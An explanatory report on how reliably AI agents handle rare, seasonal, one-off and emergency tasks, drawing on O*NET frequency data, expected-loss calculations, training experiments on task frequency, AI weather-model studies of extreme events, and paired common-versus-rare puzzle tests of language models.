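# The reliability of AI agents on rare and once-a-year tasks

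## Rare tasks and average scores

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's own software. For example, an agent handling a refund looks up the order, checks it against the refund policy and sends the money, whereas a chatbot that only explains how to issue a refund is not an agent in this sense. Much of the work that companies give to agents recurs every day or every week, but some of an organisation's most expensive work is rare. A firm closes its books once a year, moves to a new database perhaps once a decade, and restores its systems from backup only after something has gone badly wrong. Developers usually score agents by the percentage of tasks they complete, and an agent can score very high while failing at these rare jobs.

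Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent minimally, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds the pursuit of goals, which users often state in ordinary language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that agents work "with little to no human oversight". The minimal definition suits this report better, because how well people oversee agents is one of its questions. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) also excludes anything that acts physically, which would rule out robotaxis. This report includes them because their failures in unusual situations leave a public record, which is rare for office software.

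### Four sorts of rare task

A rare task makes up a very small share of an agent's workload, while a routine task comes up daily or weekly. Whether a task is rare therefore depends on the agent. An accountancy practice with three hundred clients may prepare year-end accounts throughout the spring, but each client does so only once a year.

Year-end accounts are a seasonal task. The firm knows the date months ahead and has last year's files, and the main difficulty is that rules, staff and software may have changed since then. A database migration, in which a firm moves its records from one system to another, is a one-off task. The firm can choose the date, but it has no earlier migration to copy.

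Restoring from backup is an emergency task. It is unplanned, the system is already in an abnormal state, and the tools the agent normally uses may be broken too.

The remaining kind of rare task is an unusual form of a common one. It is the hardest to plan for because, unlike the year-end close, it has no set date on which a manager can assign someone to watch it. For example, a robotaxi crosses junctions all day, but occasionally a police officer is standing in one, waving cars through a red light. The task still looks like an ordinary crossing, so the car first has to detect that the usual rules don't apply. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its vehicles in November 2026, partly over their handling of manually controlled intersections. According to an independent review cited in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), some commercial robotaxis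 can respond to officers' gestures, but the paper also lists incidents in which vehicles failed to comply.

### Rare in training, in tests or in use

Task frequency can mean how often a kind of task appears in a model's training data, in the test set that developers score it on, or in the work that a user gives it. These three frequencies can differ greatly for the same task. A company files its tax return once a year, but the public web is full of tax forms, official guidance, worked examples and taxpayers' questions, so a model may be well trained for the task. Conversely, a payroll script in a firm's in-house software may run every Friday and appear in no training text. How often a user does a task is therefore a poor indication of how often it appeared in the training data, and a finding about one kind of frequency needs further argument before it can be applied to another.

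*TabAgent* (2026) gives a small example of how rarity in training data can lead to errors. Its researchers trained a cheap classifier on a larger agent's logs to take over the agent's shortlisting step. Actions that delete or create something appeared less often in those logs than actions that read or update, and the researchers traced some of the classifier's omissions to this imbalance. The effect was modest, since they judged only 7% of the errors they sampled to be genuine omissions. They thought that adding more examples of the infrequent operations would probably reduce the effect, whereas rewording the existing examples might not.

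Rare situations can be far more common in a test set than in actual use. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argued that existing driving datasets contain mostly ordinary scenes. They searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult ones. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then discarded roughly 70% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The resulting dataset has 4,021 short segments, all chosen for their difficulty, so the test consists entirely of scenes that almost never occur on the road. Test designers can therefore choose how often rare scenes appear, but a score on a set like this doesn't estimate how the car performs on an average day.

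To see how agents are used, Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls, the single actions that agents take through their tools, from customers of its Claude models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring up to a point, but Anthropic cautioned that averages can obscure riskier uses. The figure also doesn't measure how rare a task is. Emailing a customer may be irreversible but routine, and a rare task such as a migration may take hundreds of calls, most of which someone could undo.

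### Rare tasks and rare failures

Rare failures on routine tasks differ from failures on rare tasks. Suppose an agent handles refunds all day and pays the wrong amount once in a thousand times. Because refunds are so common, the firm will collect plenty of examples of the error and can correct the fault. If the agent instead fails four times in ten at a job that comes up once a year, the firm may wait years to see a second failure.

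*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper measures this difference by running each task several times. If s is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency is (2s − 1)², and the agent's consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 10 has an average success rate of 90% and a consistency of 1. An agent that fails a tenth of the time on every task also averages 90%, but its consistency is 0.64. It then makes sense to ask what the first agent's ten failed tasks have in common, and whether rarity helps explain the failures. The consistency score alone cannot answer this, because a task can be hard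 for many reasons.

### How often workers do a task

Researchers mostly use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to identify which tasks are rare at work. It divides each occupation into tasks and records how often people who hold the job say they perform each one. O\*NET's *Task Categories* lists the seven permitted answers. These are vague, so researchers who want numbers have to supply their own. *Working with AI* (2025) assumed 260 workdays a year of eight hours each and converted the answers as follows.

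| Answer on the O\*NET scale | Assumed rhythm | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | once a year | 1 |
| More than yearly | once a quarter | 4 |
| More than monthly | twice a month | 24 |
| More than weekly | twice a week | 104 |
| Daily | once each workday | 260 |
| Several times daily | three times each workday | 780 |
| Hourly or more | once each working hour | 2,080 |

In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) convert "several times daily" to twice a day, whereas the table has three times. The loss of detail matters more at the bottom of the scale, where "yearly or less" covers both a yearly close and a migration that happens once in ten years.

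O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations. As *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) explains, O\*NET reports the percentage of workers who chose each frequency for a task, not a single frequency. Anyone sorting tasks into frequent and infrequent must therefore decide which answers count and how many workers must give them. In a sample entry from O\*NET, 61 workers rated one task: 83% answered "daily", 7% answered "hourly or more", and most of the rest chose less frequent answers. Under the conversion above, the average is about 371 times a year, well over the 260 that "daily" stands for, and the 7% account for nearly two fifths of it. An average can also hide the fact that most workers rarely do a task. If nine workers in ten do something once a year and the tenth does it daily, the average is about 27 times a year, or roughly once a fortnight.

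Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that frequency doesn't measure how long a task takes or how important it is, and that highly important tasks may be infrequent. O\*NET asks workers about importance separately, on a five-point scale. It classes a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers find it relevant and its importance averages at least 3, so a task done once a year can qualify. O\*NET does not estimate how serious the consequences of getting a task wrong would be.

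Researchers who use the scale to pick tasks for study may also discard the rare ones. Shao and colleagues studied which tasks workers want agents to do and which ones agents can do. They kept only computer-based tasks that workers perform at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The filter is sensible for a survey of everyday work, but the results, including the experts' ratings of what agents can do, don't cover the year-end close.

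### Success and loss

Two short formulas show why the omission can be expensive. Divide an agent's work into kinds of task. For each kind i, let pᵢ be its share of all jobs, sᵢ the agent's success rate on it, and cᵢ the average cost of a failure. Let N be the number of jobs in a year. Then:

Overall success = Σ pᵢ sᵢ

Expected loss = N × Σ pᵢ (1 − sᵢ) cᵢ

The symbol Σ means adding up the terms for all kinds of task. Engineers call the list of tasks with their shares of the work an operational profile. In the overall success rate, a task counts only in proportion to its share. In the expected loss, it counts in proportion to its share times its failure rate times the loss from a failure, so a very rare task can still count heavily if its failure causes an enormous loss.

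For example, an agent might do 10,000 jobs a year for a firm, of which 9,990 are routine and 10 are rare.

| | Routine | Rare | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs a year | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 99.5% | 60% | 99.46% |
| Expected failures | 49.95 | 4 | 53.95 |
| Cost of one failure | $50 | $200,000 | |
| Expected loss | $2,497.50 | $800,000 | $802,497.50 |

The overall success rate is 99.46%, but the four expected failures on rare jobs account for about 99.7% of the loss. If the developer perfected only the rare task, the average would rise by just 0.04 points, to 99.50%, and the firm would save $800,000 a year. Perfecting only the routine work would raise the average to 99.96% but save less than $2,500 a year.

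Ranking agents by average success could lead a buyer to pick the wrong product. Suppose a rival agent succeeds on 99% of the routine jobs and on all ten rare ones. Its overall score is lower, at about 99.0%, but its expected loss is $4,995, about 160 times smaller than the first agent's.

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumed costs. With these success rates, the rare jobs account for more than half of the loss once a rare failure costs more than about $625. Rare jobs can account for most of the loss even if the agent is no worse at them. If it had the same 99.5% success rate on both kinds of job, the rare ones would still produce $10,000 of expected loss, about 80% of the new total. But many rare tasks cost little to get wrong, and for those the average is not misleading.

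An expected loss is also an average over many imagined years. If a firm has one such job a year and the agent has a 60% chance of success, the expected loss is $80,000 a year. In most years, though, the firm loses nothing and the agent seems fine, and in the rest it loses $200,000.

Rabanser and colleagues use the same reasoning in their safety score, which follows a risk formula that Kaplan and Garrick published in 1981. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, by the average severity when it does, and subtract the product from 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it with the other measures would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. On their severity scale, though, a high-severity violation counts only four times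 as much as a low-severity one, whereas a rare failure in the invented example costs 4,000 times as much as a routine one. Princeton University, which runs a public tracker of agent reliability, likewise warns that infrequent but severe failures can be enough to block an agent's deployment.

### Three claims to test

The 60% in the example is made up, and evidence is needed to show whether real agents have such a weakness. The worry about rare tasks combines three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

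- Agents are less able at rare tasks. In the formulas, sᵢ is lower where pᵢ is small. Rarity in training data could cause this, but the tax return shows why rarity in use need not.
- Agents are less tested on rare tasks. Agent benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks that developers use to compare systems, lean towards everyday work, so the true sᵢ for a rare task may be anyone's guess. It could turn out to be high.
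- People oversee agents less well on rare tasks. A reviewer who catches a mistake before it takes effect keeps cᵢ small, and someone who sees a year-end close once a year may be worse at catching it than someone who checks refunds every morning.

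## Training experiments on task frequency

It is hard to tell from testing a finished model whether rarity makes agents worse at a task. If an agent fails at a database migration, the cause may be that migrations were scarce in its training data or that they are difficult. In a training experiment, researchers can separate these causes by training several copies of a model, changing only how often one task appears in the training data, and comparing the results. Because this is expensive, most such experiments use small models and simple tasks. They can show that rarity in training causes errors, and how, but not how large the effect is in the agents that companies now sell.

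### Learning in order of utility

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments, in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, to find out why large models learn tasks that small models do not learn from the same data. They began with a miniature model and a mixture of simple prediction tasks. To do a task well, the model has to learn several features, which are patterns in the input that help predict the answer. A feature's weight is how much the task's error falls once the model has learned the feature. The model has room for a fixed number of features across all the tasks.

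Huang and colleagues proved that the best model in this setting keeps the features with the highest utility, where

u = the task's frequency in training × the feature's weight in the task

The rule follows because training reduces the average error over all examples. A feature that greatly reduces the error on one example in twenty can lower that average by less than a feature that slightly reduces the error on each of the other nineteen.

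Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the training examples and a rare task 5%. Each task has four features, with weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × weight | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.2375 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.1056 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.0594 |
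| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.0500 |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.05 × 1/4 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | Rare task, third | 0.05 × 1/9 | 0.0056 |
| 8 | Rare task, fourth | 0.05 × 1/16 | 0.0031 |

The rare task's most important feature ranks only fifth overall, so a model with room for four features learns all of the common task and none of the rare one. Its average performance still looks good because it has removed 95% of the total error. If it had room for one more feature, its error on the rare task would fall by about 70%.

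The developer could also leave the model as it is and add examples of the rare task. If the rare task's share of the training data rose from 5% to 6%, its first feature would have a utility of 0.0600, just above the 0.0588 of the common task's fourth feature. The four-feature model would then learn the rare task's first feature in place of the least important part of the common task. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in training may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model.

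The researchers tested the rule by training miniature models of various sizes on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the errors matched the predictions. Training for up to ten times longer brought no improvement, so the small models' failures were not caused by too little training. A small model could have learned any one of the tasks if trained on it alone, so the rare tasks were not too hard for small models either.

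When the researchers made some tasks more complex than others by spreading their weight over more features, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A complex task could be learned later than a rarer but simpler one. On this account, agents may be fairly reliable on a rare task that depends on one or two plain rules, while a rare task with dozens of exceptions is at a disadvantage because of both its rarity and its complexity.

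### Why rare examples fade

Huang and colleagues also traced how a small model loses what it has learned about the rare task during training. After each batch of examples, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the error on that batch. When a batch includes a rare example, part of the adjustment helps with the rare task. The next batches contain only common examples. While the model still makes errors on those, the program keeps making relatively large adjustments to correct them, often to the same parameters, which undoes the earlier change. By the time another rare example arrives, the model may have to learn the task almost from scratch.

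The paper works this out for a model with a single neuron, which can line up with the common task or with the rare one. Suppose an update from the rare task has turned the neuron slightly in its direction. Each common update that follows shrinks the turn by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, the size of a single correction. After G common updates, the fraction left is

(1 − 2η)^G

With a learning rate of 0.01, 67% of the turn survives 20 common updates, but only 13% survives 100.

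A larger model loses less of what it learns from rare examples. It has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which they produce little error and so change the model only slightly. It also has spare capacity, so it retains what it learned from one rare example until the next arrives, and the learning accumulates.

Huang and colleagues tested this by varying the spacing of the rare examples while keeping their total number fixed. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch. Wider gaps hurt models of every size, but they hurt small models far more than large ones.

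### Injected tasks in language models

The researchers then trained real language models from the open OLMo family, at five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text. They inserted two puzzles that the text was unlikely to contain already. For each puzzle, they drew 100 random tokens and gave each one a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison puzzle, an example consists of two of these tokens followed by a third that stands for "true" or "false", depending on whether the first has the smaller number. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for "true". In the other puzzle, the answer is the sum of the two numbers, wrapping around to 0 at 100. The researchers kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs out of the training data, so a model that had only memorised its examples would fail on them.

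The puzzles' frequency in training ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, roughly from a thousand examples in every batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the puzzles at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did, and could answer pairs that were not in their training data. The addition puzzle was harder, and only the larger models, at the higher frequencies, progressed from memorising its examples to solving new ones.

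The spacing of examples mattered here too. One run had one example of the comparison puzzle in every batch. Others had ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth, so the total was the same in each run. Short gaps made almost no difference, but longer ones left the model with a higher error on the puzzle.

Huang and colleagues tested whether interference was responsible by comparing the direction of the corrections from ordinary text with the direction that would have helped the model with the puzzle. A score of 0 means the two are unrelated. The score for the 20-million-parameter model averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the puzzle relied on. The score for the 1-billion-parameter model was almost exactly 0.

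The gaps in these experiments are measured in training steps, not calendar time. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so documents about year-end accounts appear throughout training even though the work is seasonal. The result would matter more to a firm that kept retraining its agent on each day's work, because examples of the year-end close would then arrive together once a year, with months of routine work in between. Huang and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but their mechanism would do the most harm there.

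The paper acknowledges several limits, chiefly that it did not test larger models or models trained for much longer relative to their size. Today's leading agents very probably run on models far bigger than 4 billion parameters. By the paper's theory, such models should retain much rarer tasks, so the failures it found may now affect only extremely rare ones. The paper also used frequencies similar to those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, and it warns that results could differ for even rarer tasks. Even the lowest frequency tested adds up to about 5,000 examples over a full run of 50,000 batches. A firm's in-house migration procedure is unlikely to have contributed nearly that many to a model's training.

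Another limit of the miniature model is that its tasks have no features in common, so practice on one can never help with another. Real tasks overlap a great deal, so the model probably underestimates how well agents can do on rare ones. A bookkeeper who has closed the books for eleven months knows most of what it takes to close the year, and an agent might benefit in the same way.

### Robots with few demonstrations

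Work on robot arms gives some idea of how much carries over, and it is closer to agents' work because a robot has to complete a series of actions. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) studied robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations of ten household tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. It removed demonstrations unevenly, so that a few tasks had most of those that remained. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) used the same method and reports the counts. In the full set, each task has between 38 and 47 demonstrations. In the reduced set, the most common task keeps all 46, the second has 28, the fifth has 11 and the wine bottle task has 5.

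The robots failed at the rare tasks mainly because their spatial reasoning got worse. They had plenty of practice reaching for objects in the common tasks, but the skill did not carry over by itself. The researchers then made new training data by inserting the rare tasks' objects into successful reaching movements from the common tasks. Performance on the rare tasks rose significantly, in simulation and on real robots, with no loss on the common ones. The method also beat the baseline when the researchers shuffled which tasks were rare, so its success did not depend on a lucky choice of tasks.

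Five demonstrations are both a small number and a small share of the total, and this design cannot separate the effects of the two. The remedy is still encouraging for agents, because a developer with few recordings of a year-end close may be able to build useful ones from month-end closes.

### Weather models without strong cyclones

AI weather models allow an unusually clean experiment, though they are not agents because they take no actions. Researchers can delete a kind of event from a model's training data and then check its forecasts against what the weather did. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, which learns from past global weather. They trained it on data for 1979 to 2015, with and without the strongest tropical cyclones, and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, the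 highest class, from 2018 to 2023. To allow for chance, they trained five copies on each version of the data, 25 models in all.

| What the researchers removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no Category 3–5 storms | About as good as with all the data |
| All Category 3–5 storms, also a quarter of the data | Far too weak |
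| Category 3–5 storms in one ocean basin only | Much better than with none, usually worse than with all |

The random removal serves as a control, showing that the model failed because it lacked strong storms rather than because it had less data. The failure was also dangerous, as the forecasts for Hurricane Lee show. Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour within a day in 2023. Almost all 255 forecasts from the models with full data had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from the models without strong storms had it weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate Category 3, and nothing indicated that these forecasts were wrong.

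The usual scores also gave no warning, because the models trained with and without strong storms did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

In the versions trained without strong storms from only one basin, strong Atlantic cyclones helped the model forecast strong Pacific ones, and vice versa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the model trained without strong cyclones from that basin matched the one trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many of them have equally low air pressure at the centre. They draw their energy from a different process. Carry-over seems to depend on whether two events work in the same way, which a single shared measurement does not reliably show. By analogy, experience with a migration to one database may prepare an agent for a migration to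 another, while experience with a deletion script that merely uses similar commands may not.

Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of extreme weather. They removed all the strong storms from the training data and did not try keeping a tenth or a hundredth of them. Their result therefore applies to tasks that are absent from training, and does not show how few examples would have been enough.

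### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A second line of weather research tests existing models on events more extreme than any in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified where and when the weather in 2020 broke a local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the leading European forecasting model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics.

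The AI models mostly beat HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few of these events and made them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

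By October 2026 several groups had disputed this. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the three AI models each produce a single forecast, and that training pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the evidence one morning supports equal chances of 38°C and 42°C, and the record is 41°C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40°C. Anyone who checks only the days on which the record fell will find this forecast 2 degrees too low every time, even though no other single forecast would do better on average. Underestimates on record days therefore do not by themselves prove that a model cannot handle new conditions.

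Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They ran a second comparison on events that the models had forecast to break a record, whether or not they did, and HRES still came out ahead. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule. HRES forecasts records much more often, so it does well when the rule penalizes misses and badly when it penalizes false alarms. The paper also found that all the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used the same statistical method to correct each model's forecasts before comparing them. After correction, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and Fuxi, were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking levels.

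Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem because they produce a range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the European centre's physics-based equivalent on the record-breaking weather of 2022. They counted every case, so both false alarms and misses lowered a model's score. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length, and their lead on heat grew for records broken by the widest margins. Their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found that AI models did better on record heat in all regions, and weather station readings confirmed this.

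The broad claim that AI models fail beyond their training data has thus not held up, at least for temperature. The criticism weakens the cyclone experiment much less. Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model trained in the same way, so any pull towards the average would have affected them all. It cannot explain why only the versions whose training data lacked strong storms failed so badly.

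### The hurricane model of 2026

Google DeepMind did the opposite of the deletion experiment and gave its model extra cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained simultaneously on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The weather data total about 20 terabytes and the cyclone database about 10 megabytes, or one part in two million. The cyclone database influenced the model far more than its size suggests, because the developers made the storms' position, strength and extent separate training targets.

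On storms from 2023 and 2024, WeatherNext Cyclones' five-day forecasts of position were off by 230 km on average, against 370 km for the European physics-based system. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, a gain about as large as that of the previous ten years. It was also better at predicting rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. On a measure that divides correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, it scored 0.5, while the best earlier models scored just under 0.3.

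Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the conventional view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events, and for cyclones they clearly do. The results don't contradict those of Sun and colleagues, whose model was trained on data with no strong tropical cyclones. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn very rare events if the data includes some good examples and training gives them enough weight. Physics-based models are still useful, too. The standard blend of models that US forecasters use for wind speed beat WeatherNext Cyclones at longer range, and combining the two did better than the blend alone for forecasts up to five days ahead.

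The quality of the examples mattered as well as their number. General weather data are on too coarse a grid to show a cyclone's peak winds, so a model trained only on them will forecast winds that are too weak. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found this in FGN, a DeepMind model trained only on such data. FGN predicted the path better than the European system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Some of a model's apparent weakness on rare events may therefore come from poor records of those events.

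A model can predict cyclones well overall and still do poorly on unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storms from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the rare storms that turn abruptly. Pangu-Weather is one of the older models that produce a single forecast, and newer ones may do better.

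### The mix of tasks in reinforcement learning

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. The developer decides how often each task comes up, so a task that is rare on the web need not be rare in this training. The obvious experiment would vary one task's share of the attempts, hold everything else fixed and measure how well the model learns it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for language-model agents, though two come close.

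In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on several tasks at once, with each task equally likely to come up. In one mixture, basic arithmetic produced corrections to the model whose squared size was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, although the model soon had little left to learn from arithmetic. How often a task comes up in training is therefore a poor measure of how much the model learns from it.

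The researchers also tried sampling tasks in proportion to the size of their corrections, which gave the models more arithmetic and fewer hard problems. The largest model's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 34.2% on the hardest set of mathematics problems and rose from 99.2% to 99.6% on arithmetic, but one of the smaller models improved slightly in average mathematics accuracy. Every task still received at least a tenth of the attempts, so none was as rare as a yearly job.

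Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, went the other way and gave more practice to the tasks furthest from being solved. Their method measures the gap gᵢ between the robot's score on task i and a target score, and moves the task's share of the practice towards

qᵢ = exp(η gᵢ) / Σ exp(η gⱼ)

Here η sets how strongly the method favours the weak tasks. With η = 2 and two tasks whose gaps are 0.6 and 0.1, the weaker task would get about 73% of the practice. In simulated robot tasks, the method raised performance on the worst task compared with existing ways of sampling.

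The tasks in that study were hard, not rare, but the method would work as well for a rare task because it does not depend on how often the task comes up in use. The developer still needs to have put the task on the list and have a way to score it. Extra practice may also achieve little at first. As Wu and colleagues explain, a model that fails at nearly every attempt produces few successes for training to strengthen, and the corrections shrink towards zero. A developer might then have to start with worked demonstrations or an easier version of the task.

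## Common and rare versions of the same task

Researchers outside the big AI companies cannot retrain a commercial model with one task made rarer, but they can give the finished model two versions of a task that take the same steps, one common on the web and the other rare. If the model does much better on the common version, the most likely explanation is how often each version appears in the training data. The test works best with small puzzles, because it is hard to find two versions of a year-end close that differ only in how common they are. The results are therefore direct evidence about language models but only indirect evidence about agents.

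### Ciphers, acronyms and sorting

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of the same tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "well" becomes "jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "iqxx". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases. But the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web than the shift of 12, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

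The researchers encoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a 13-letter shift and with a 12-letter shift, and told GPT-4 the size of the shift each time. GPT-4 decoded the 13-letter version perfectly. For the 12-letter version, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to doubt it.

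They then tried all 25 possible shifts and counted how often each one appears in C4, a public collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% for every other shift. It scored 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2, although a shift of 2 is, if anything, easier. Accuracy did not strictly follow frequency in C4, since GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common.

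McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on seven pairs, counting encoding and decoding separately, and it did better on the common version in every pair. The table gives its accuracy on five of the pairs.

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Decode a shift of 2 | about 50% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
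| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's code that adds "-ay" | Translate into an invented code that adds "-uv" | 39% | 13% |

To check whether reverse order is harder in itself, the researchers also tested numbers, for which ascending and descending order appear about equally often in C4. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so reverse order alone was not the obstacle.

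### The same puzzles on a reasoning model

GPT-4 had to answer these puzzles immediately, without working through them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the puzzles on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason in steps before answering. The gap between the common and rare versions nearly vanished. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

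Scores that close to perfect could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they gave o1 lists of words that all began with "i", so it had to compare later letters too. It did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. On ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but worse with 12 than with 13 when the message was an unlikely sentence.

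o1 also used far more tokens to reason through the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than the common ones, even where its accuracy was almost the same. For the other three kinds of task, it used about the same number for both versions. An agent may therefore need more time and money for a rare task, even when it gets the task right.

McCoy and colleagues measured a separate effect that is easy to confuse with task frequency. They kept the cipher the same and changed only how likely the answer was as a piece of English. The accuracy of o1 ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Their earlier paper explains this with Bayes' rule:

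P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

A model that is unsure how the cipher works leans towards whichever possible answer is most common in ordinary text. Suppose the coded letters fit an odd sentence three times as well as a plain one, but the plain one is ten times as likely to appear in English. The model then favours the plain sentence by ten to three. This can also happen in routine work, for example when a customer sends a genuine invoice for a very unusual amount.

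The effect clearly shrank between GPT-4 and o1, and newer models may make no errors even on the harder lists and ciphers, but no one appears to have repeated these paired puzzles on models from 2025 or 2026.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

The closest test of newer models is *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which asked five models to solve 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match, in both mainstream and very obscure languages. The code-sharing site GitHub has 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems, even with the language's documentation in the prompt.

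Rarity is only part of the reason, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which a program uses to move along a strip of memory and change its contents. The scores also don't closely follow how common each language is. Befunge-98 has only 86 GitHub projects, far fewer than Brainfuck, but it had the highest score.

The result changed greatly when the models could work as agents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six agents the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents could run their programs any number of times, keep useful files from one problem to the next and submit up to three answers per problem. An agent running on GPT-5.4, one of the models in the earlier study, solved 99.7% of the problems.

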